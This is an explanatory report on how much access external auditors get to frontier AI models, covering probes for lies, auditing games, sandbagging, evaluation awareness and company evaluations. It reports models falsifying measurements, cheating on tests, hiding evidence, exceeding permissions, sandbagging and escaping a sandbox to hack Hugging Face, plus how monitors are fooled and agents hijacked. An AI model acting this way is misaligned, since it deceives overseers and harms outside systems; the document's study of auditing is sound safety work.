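| AL1 | black-box, with the raw chain of thought, checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the option to switch off classifiers | the system prompt, topics left out of the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | at least 20 |
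| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the program picks tokens, and the classifiers' responses | AL1 plus the methods of internal tests and the settings of the model's tools | at least 20 |
| AL3 | AL2 plus all activations and gradients, unusual kinds of fine-tuning, and the classifiers themselves | AL2 plus full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and the safeguards' thresholds | more than 20 |

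They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when a model's release depends on the result. In their view, AL1 is the minimum the code requires, and companies could clearly offer AL2 already. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Even AL1 gives far more access than a customer gets, and evaluators have often had less than AL1. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company can't make up for withholding one kind of access by granting another. For example, an evaluator with only black-box access to a model would struggle to find a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, even if they could read the whole training dataset.

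Brundage and colleagues ask how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusions. Their levels apply to a whole company, including models it hasn't released:

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | black-box, plus logits, reasoning and some documents | abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
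| AAL-2, moderate | months | grey-box, plus safety documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | years | white-box, with authority to examine anything | deception that defeats the monitoring itself | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | completely new ways to evade inspectors | several million dollars a year |

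They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 for the leading ones soon. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, and the costs are very uncertain. AAL-4 is meant for cases like a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

An AAL-1 auditor mostly relies on what the company says. White-box access to one model wouldn't change that by itself, because the company could hand over a different model from the one it sells, or fail to mention another model. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the model they tested matches the one in use, and would repeat some of the company's own tests.

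### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that testing can reveal a model's faults but can't prove that it has none. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors can miss faults they don't think to look for. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't solve this, because the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

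They argue that white-box access helps in three ways. Auditors can use gradients to find prompts that no human would think of, including strings of apparent nonsense. They can fine-tune the model to test whether it still has abilities that the developer tried to remove. And they can look in its activations for information that doesn't appear in its answers. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters people by changing its answers to suit their politics. She could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but she might ask about the wrong subjects. She could instead train a classifier to tell from the activations which users had said they were conservative. If the classifier failed, that would be better evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt to users' politics, but only if the classifier was capable of finding the information when it was there.

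In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, who audits algorithms from the outside for a living, dismisses the paper as what happens when academics write about work done mostly outside academia. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

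*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the least an auditor should have. It also points out that this access has advantages, since it works on any kind of model and measures how the system will behave when people use it. An auditor who studies activations still has to show that what she finds affects what the model does.

Later experiments support the premises about gaming the tests and about fine-tuning fairly well. The evidence on reading activations is much more mixed.

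### Trading access for data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing further into a model, asking it more questions or using more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to do the auditor's job, and varied all three resources together.

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's final output. At higher levels, it received the logits or token probabilities, then the activations of the hidden layers between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. They ran each combination of access, data and computing power 64 times and looked for combinations that did equally well.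 Where they found them, a company that refuses to show its model's internals could offer more queries instead.

The first task was to measure unfairness. The *fairness gap* is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the prediction for person x and A is the person's group. If a program approves 60% of men and 50% of women for a loan, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and allowed the probes between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each gap.

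Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. Seeing further into the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and an auditor who wants a better estimate of an average mainly needs a larger sample. A bank would have a good reason to withhold its model's activations from this auditor, but not to limit her to ten queries.

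In the second task, a dishonest company answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor might submit a woman's loan application and unknowingly receive the decision on a similar application from a man. The researchers built 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute inputs that reversed the decision but were hard to spot.

They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, P(s<sub>dishonest</sub> > s<sub>honest</sub>), counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

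Probes given only the final decision scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the logit raised the average score by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by hardly anything, and the first layer by 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and so keeps traces of which application the model really received. These results support Casper and colleagues' point that a developer can fool an auditor who sees only outputs. But an average of 0.69 is well short of reliable, and these classifiers took only five numbers as input.

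### Detecting lies

The third task used language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes had to pick out the lies without seeing the instructions. These are the average results:

| Transcripts | Hidden layers | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 100 |
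|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | about 0.73 | 27 |
| 3,000 | none | 0.90 | 10 |
| 100 | one | 0.92 | 8 |
| 3,000 | one | 0.98 | 2 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in data, and the best result used both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes used only a 256-number summary of the layer for each reply. A company could provide these summaries while revealing very little about how it built the model.

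The results differed widely from the averages for some models. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on a Mistral model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for the Mistral model. A regulator who studied only Gemma might conclude that auditors hardly need access to internals, which would be wrong for the Mistral model.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as a model denying knowledge because the user had announced a harmful purpose, or deliberately choosing an answer it wouldn't normally give. With all the data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones, which means the probes put 33 pairs out of 100 in the wrong order. On the deliberately chosen answers, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data usually made the probes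 slightly worse on new lies, and more access sometimes did too. The probes had probably learned to recognise a model following an instruction to lie, but auditors worry most about lies a model tells without being instructed to.

Narrow training data may be part of the cause. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 different sources, including games of deception, invented tool results and long conversations with disreputable characters. They then tested the probes on two versions of a model that both denied, in the same words, having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was true, but no reader could tell which was which from the text alone. The best probe scored 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the true denials. Hollinsworth and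 colleagues report that an earlier team had found probes ineffective in the same setting.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate causes trouble when lies are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then among 100,000 replies such a probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag about 3,000 honest replies. Somebody would have to investigate about 30 false alarms for every real lie.

Internals added much less when the evidence was already visible. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes for catching AI agents that were secretly working on a second task. The probes scored 0.987, while a language model that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977. The probes' main advantage on this task was that they cost far less to run.

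### Looking for planted faults

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known one in 2025. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The successful team had outside-the-box access as well as white-box access, and the training data may have helped it more than the weights did, though the result is often used as an argument for white-box access.

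A later experiment partly separates the two. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of one language model that describes another model's activations in words, and a second that tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Researchers train the pair to reconstruct the activations as accurately as possible, so the description has to contain real information. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, AI agents using this tool could sometimes work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. Dubach (2026) reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that they succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time, though this was four to five times the rate of the comparison methods.

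White-box tools have done less well in larger tests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

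With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best addition was a helper program that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the rate to 58.0%. No white-box tool came close to that rate. These tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the helper program raised it to 86.6%. One white-box tool, which adjusted the activations to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

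The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes ignored useful evidence from a tool or couldn't separate it from noise. It is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. The successful methods were black-box only in a technical sense, because they involved bypassing the chat format or writing the first words of the model's reply. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow either, so a company could block the most useful methods while still claiming to offer black-box access.

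Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pando* that internals can also seem more useful than they are because an auditor with white-box tools may discover something she could have learned by asking the model. To measure what the tools add beyond asking, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule, such as approving a request only when logging is off and the risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some gave no explanation and some confidently described a false one. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

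When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and most other tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also proved that the improvement from internals can't exceed √(I/2), where I is the information they provide about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows from its answers and explanations. If the explanations are complete and true, I is zero and the internals can't help. Casper and colleagues were therefore right that unreliable explanations are a reason to look inside, but doing so helped only a little in this experiment.

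The benefit of white-box access also depends on the type of fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped an AI auditor find biases about race, but one of them lowered the auditor's success score on biases about age by 0.21.

Evidence from a model's internals can make an audit look more thorough than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), audit reports cited about ten pieces of evidence when the auditor had internal evidence and about four when it had only the model's outputs. When the researchers shuffled the information about which internal evidence was relevant, the reports still cited almost ten.

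### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might conceal an ability during tests, such as the ability to make a weapon. This is called *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

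The auditing team initially had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and read activations with probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's mistakes. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also responded to the honest models' odd habits.

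The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full ability. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still got three models wrong, because fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too.

Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a model that developed this behaviour by itself might be harder to retrain than one with a password. But fine-tuning is useful even if an auditor can't tell which models are sandbagging. If she wants to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon, she can fine-tune it on a few correct answers and measure what it does afterwards. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this routinely. This is a good argument for AL2, and fine-tuning doesn't require the auditor to read the model's activations.

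### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can make any behavioural test unreliable, since a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Evaluators usually look for it by reading the model's chain of thought, as Apollo did with GPT-5.5, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this makes black-box tests inadequate for detecting deception. Its best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers deleted the parts of o3's reasoning in which it speculated about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Believing it was being tested therefore made o3 behave better. Evaluators who wanted to repeat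 the experiment wouldn't need access to the model's activations, but they would need permission to edit its reasoning, which customers and most evaluators don't have.

For activations, Apollo relies on Anthropic's work. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time, and unspoken signs in the activations 6.5% of the time. Dubach reports that natural language autoencoders detected such signs in 26% of transcripts from a programming test, while Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports less than 1% for real conversations.

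Anthropic already uses these tools before releasing models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tools revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. In another case, an early version of Mythos Preview gained computer permissions it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

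It is hard to know how far to trust such descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the program writing them is a full language model, so it can add inferences of its own. A programming test often looks like one, so the describing model might recognize it even if the model under examination had not. Nobody can directly observe what a model believes about its situation, so there are no known answers to check the descriptions against.

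Changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes gives more convincing evidence than a description does. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. However, changing activations can have side effects, as the failed honesty tool in AuditBench shows.

Apollo wants evaluators to have access to activations, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and the same methods companies use to suppress evaluation awareness. It evaluates models for AI companies, so deeper access would make its services more valuable. It also says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, which goes further than its evidence. But its proposal for *access parity* is sensible. If a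 company used a kind of access in its own safety tests, external evaluators would get the equivalent unless the company could show that they didn't need it. The rule could apply before anyone had settled how well a particular tool works. If a company cites a reading of activations as evidence that its model is safe, an outsider can't check the claim without those activations.

### The claim decides the access

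An auditor can often disprove a safety claim with much less access than she would need to support it. If a company says its chatbot never explains how to make nerve gas, one transcript of it doing so is enough to disprove the claim. To support the claim that the model *couldn't* explain it, she would want a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and permission to fine-tune the model. She would need the training records to check claims about how the company filtered its training data, and a safety committee's minutes to check whether it approved the release.

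The hardest claim to support is that a model has no hidden aims. Researchers have tested methods for checking this almost entirely on faults they planted, usually with a short round of fine-tuning and often in fairly small models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that find planted faults would also find ones that arise naturally.

Suppose an auditor initially assigns probability p to a model having a hidden aim, and her methods would find such an aim with probability d. If she finds nothing, and her methods never raise a false alarm, the probability of a hidden aim falls to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). If p is 10% and d is 15%, the top of the range in Anthropic's auditing game, the probability falls only to 8.6%. If d is instead 58%, the best overall rate in AuditBench, it falls to 4.5%. Auditors who report finding no hidden aims should therefore also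 report how often the same methods find a planted one in a similar model.

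## What evaluators have learned by testing from outside

Most external evaluators work from their own offices. The developer gives them an account on its servers, usually shortly before a release, and they run their tests over the internet. Even this kind of access was rare in 2023 and 2024. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists results for GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and then nothing until GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after that model's release. Google let outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, but several worked on it only one to three days a week. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Someone involved in METR's early work with Anthropic blamed fairly ordinary problems, saying that the company was rebuilding its systems and both organisations kept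 changing their contact people.

### What companies gave their testers in 2025

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies about the deepest access they had given any outside tester. The five possible answers, from shallowest to deepest, were an ordinary customer interface, a version without filters, a version without training to refuse, fine-tuning, and direct access to activations or weights. No company that answered, then or later in the year, chose fine-tuning or direct access.

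The Future of Life Institute published a fuller comparison in late 2025. The table combines it with the testing time that Charnock and colleagues reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A *base model* is one that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

| Model | Deepest access for any tester | Longest test before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | helpful-only or base model | two to three weeks | early checkpoints and launch candidates |
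| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | black-box, filters off | three to five weeks | a preview version |
| xAI's Grok-4 | helpful-only or base model | more than five weeks | the version it released |
| Zhipu's GLM-4.6 | helpful-only or base model | not given | not given |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | under a week | an early version |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

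Most of these answers come from the companies themselves, and a long test isn't necessarily a good one. xAI reported the most testing time but didn't name its testers, so nobody can ask them how they used it. OpenAI named nine organisations, and Zhipu named a Chinese academy under the industry ministry.

Outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 after many OpenAI employees were already using the model, whereas xAI and Zhipu said their tests came first. A test that ends just before public release can still protect customers, but it comes too late to prevent harm from internal deployment.

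The time evaluators get for testing has not obviously increased since then. In September 2026, METR reported that it had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for even a minor update.

### GPT-5

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), GPT-5's testers received early checkpoints and some of the company's own results. Testers working on biology and hacking tried the model with and without its safeguards. Several other organisations could read the raw chain of thought.

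METR was one of the organisations that read GPT-5's reasoning. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to search that reasoning, which turned up many cases of cheating on tasks. The same search made METR more confident that GPT-5 wasn't deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to establish that METR's measurements weren't misleading. METR concluded that a model slightly better than GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous through automating AI research, or through copying itself and operating outside anyone's control.

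Apollo Research looked for deception. It put GPT-5 in 24 simulated situations in which the model could gain something by acting covertly. In one group of tests, the model had to report measurements to an auditor, and an honest report might lead regulators to shut the organisation down. Some of its instructions gave it a mild goal, and others told it that nothing else mattered. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* gives these rates:

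| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, average over all situations | 5.1% | 2.5% | 28.4% |
| False measurement, mild goal | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| False measurement, strong goal | 1% | 21% | 99% |

The difference between the two versions of GPT-5 suggests that its honesty depends heavily on the training that the helpful-only version lacks. That is a concern if users might be able to undo this training. Customers couldn't have discovered the difference with an ordinary account.

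The reasoning also helped evaluators distinguish lies from mistakes. When GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature, it invented a backup refrigerator and made up a reading for that. In some of these cases, the model justified its actions in one part of its reasoning and recognised them as deceptive in another. An evaluator who saw only the final report might have mistaken the false number for a careless error.

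Apollo found that GPT-5 reasoned about how somebody would grade its work in 48% of runs, and recognised a test of its alignment or honesty in 14%. Apollo has withdrawn its earlier inference that GPT-5 behaved well because it thought somebody was watching. The inference rested on Apollo's finding, reported in OpenAI's system card, that GPT-5 deceived less often in runs where it noticed a test. Some situations look a lot like tests and also produce little deception, so pooling all the runs creates a correlation between noticing a test and deceiving less. Within most situations there was no correlation, and in one GPT-5 deceived more often when it noticed the test. Apollo had also defined deception too broadly in a coding task, where a stricter definition cut the rate from 57% to 2.1%.

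Apollo got good data from its access to the reasoning but still drew the wrong conclusion at first. Two or three weeks is not much time to find an error like that. A better way to settle the question is to edit the reasoning and see whether the behaviour changes, as researchers did with o3. Apollo said it wanted to try this with GPT-5.

### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what each did that summer.

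CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and found two security flaws. It at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a *hijacking* attack, which tricks an AI agent into following somebody else's instructions. The combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

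Early access to the product helped CAISI understand the design, but CAISI carried out the attack on the version OpenAI had already released. A skilled criminal might therefore have found the same flaws, though probably more slowly.

The British institute got much deeper access. From May 2025 it looked for *universal jailbreaks*, single techniques that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden question, in this case about biological weapons. OpenAI gave it:

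- prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released;
- helpful-only models;
- its internal rules on biological misuse;
- the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse;
- the ability to switch off some safeguards and test the others separately.

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute attacked each new version as OpenAI repaired the last. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some about gaps that could let dangerous material in or out without triggering any check.

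By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker along the way. This is OpenAI's account of a project that went well, and it leaves out how many of the problems remained. It is still decent evidence for deep access, because the institute found some failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to discover. However, both institutes were mainly helping OpenAI, and neither was deciding whether it should release the product.

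Such tests have continued. The system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on biology tests by CAISI and SecureBio.

### When the tests stop working

A remote test can fail even when the evaluator has good access. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning and to a version that OpenAI called "railfree". OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its own harness for running the model, which should help outsiders get the model's best performance.

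METR wanted to measure Sol's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
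|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, relying instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores from OpenAI.

The same month, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR would have needed harder tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its own tests as a supplement. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model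 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

These evaluators had more access than METR had in 2023, but their conclusions depended more on the company's information. That isn't necessarily worse, since a company's own scores may be better evidence than an outsider's easy test. But a reader who sees "independent evaluation" in a system card may not realize how much the conclusions depend on the company.

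Models that conceal things pose another problem for remote testing. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed Sol's misbehaviour and told METR about it, because a company that catches this should also catch worse. This argument is only moderately strong, because a company that catches clumsy concealment still can't tell how much careful concealment it misses, and in one incident that OpenAI reported, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. If monitors caught a later model misbehaving less often, the model might be better behaved or just better at avoiding them. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't distinguish these possibilities, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

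### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

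Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read its raw reasoning. The companies also provided private information about the model's abilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their models were improving. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

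METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work, or to look as if they had. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled, as a METR researcher working inside Anthropic confirmed.

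METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Nobody could have reached this conclusion from public system cards. A card usually describes one model around the time of its release, while METR compared evidence on the best models that employees were using at four companies in the same month, including some incidents that the companies had reported only to METR. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning work well only if the agent has to write its reasoning down, and METR learned enough about the models' architecture to conclude that none of them could reason at length without writing. It also measured how well models did on four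 benchmarks when they couldn't reason in writing first.

METR had to take other things largely on trust. The companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If one had, the reasoning might read clearly and still be a poor guide to what the model was doing. METR ran experiments on how misleading reasoning can be, but these can't establish what happened during training. It also relied on each company to provide its best model and report its incidents fully. Participation was voluntary, and a company could leave quietly or have private details removed.

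### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A company's public statement is easier to judge when an outsider has seen both the statement and the evidence behind it. METR has been in this position with Anthropic since October 2025. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It shared an unredacted report again in early 2026, when METR reviewed the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage people's work.

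METR's review of May 2026 was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and had cited a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the possible answers were too coarse, and that people are bad at such estimates. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, months after the release, nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research.

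Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called the review relatively lightweight.

METR saw far more for its November review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received. The list includes metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

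In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of research in Anthropic's safety policy, and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had.

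The disagreement is partly about one number. In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was therefore consistent with the evidence, but a reader could have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

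METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. The unreleased models mattered to this estimate. Mowshowitz points out that from the public models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that hard to believe. Private data on computing power also let METR rule out the explanation that Anthropic had started to increase its training computation faster.

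METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October. Most readers can't check that figure, because METR had to leave out much of the evidence. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual data requests, so METR might not have noticed if something important was missing.

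## Evaluators working inside the company

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it had to trust the company to send it the right records. An *embedded assessment* gives evaluators a better chance of finding relevant records the company didn't send. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines it as giving independent evaluators about the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, usually from a desk in the company's offices. Inspectors in some other industries already work this way. The US keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and an American slaughterhouse can't kill an animal for food unless a federal inspector is present.

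The case for having outside evaluators work inside AI companies is that some serious risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. The size of these risks depends on both the model and the company's own systems, such as its monitoring. Outsiders who test the finished model can't see those systems, so some need to work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a version of this argument and claims that tests of finished models "could not have caught" a break-in that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026.

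### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some internal models in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, with restricted access to the internet. The models found a flaw in the server that fetched software packages for the sandbox and used it to get out. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

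OpenAI had earlier reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. That figure may have been accurate for the activity it described, but the monitors that read a model's chain of thought did not run on these hacking tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

The incident is good evidence that serious harm can happen before release, and it wasn't the only one. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet from badly configured test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. In August, NPR reported a similar case at Meta. All of these happened during hacking tests, in which a company asks a model to attack something, so they are weaker evidence about everyday internal work such as writing code. Other serious risks, such as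 a criminal using a model to make a weapon, arise mainly after release, and remote testing works quite well for those.

The break-in also depended heavily on OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI had fixed the package server, the models might have stayed in the sandbox, and if the monitors had been running, somebody might have noticed the escape sooner. An evaluator who had studied only the models would have learned that they were skilled hackers, but not that the sandbox had a way out.

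Outsiders can see some of these things, but not all. A test of the finished model couldn't have prevented a break-in that happened earlier. But an evaluator with a list of which tests the monitors covered could have spotted the gap in monitoring without visiting OpenAI. METR had already used questionnaires and private records from four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

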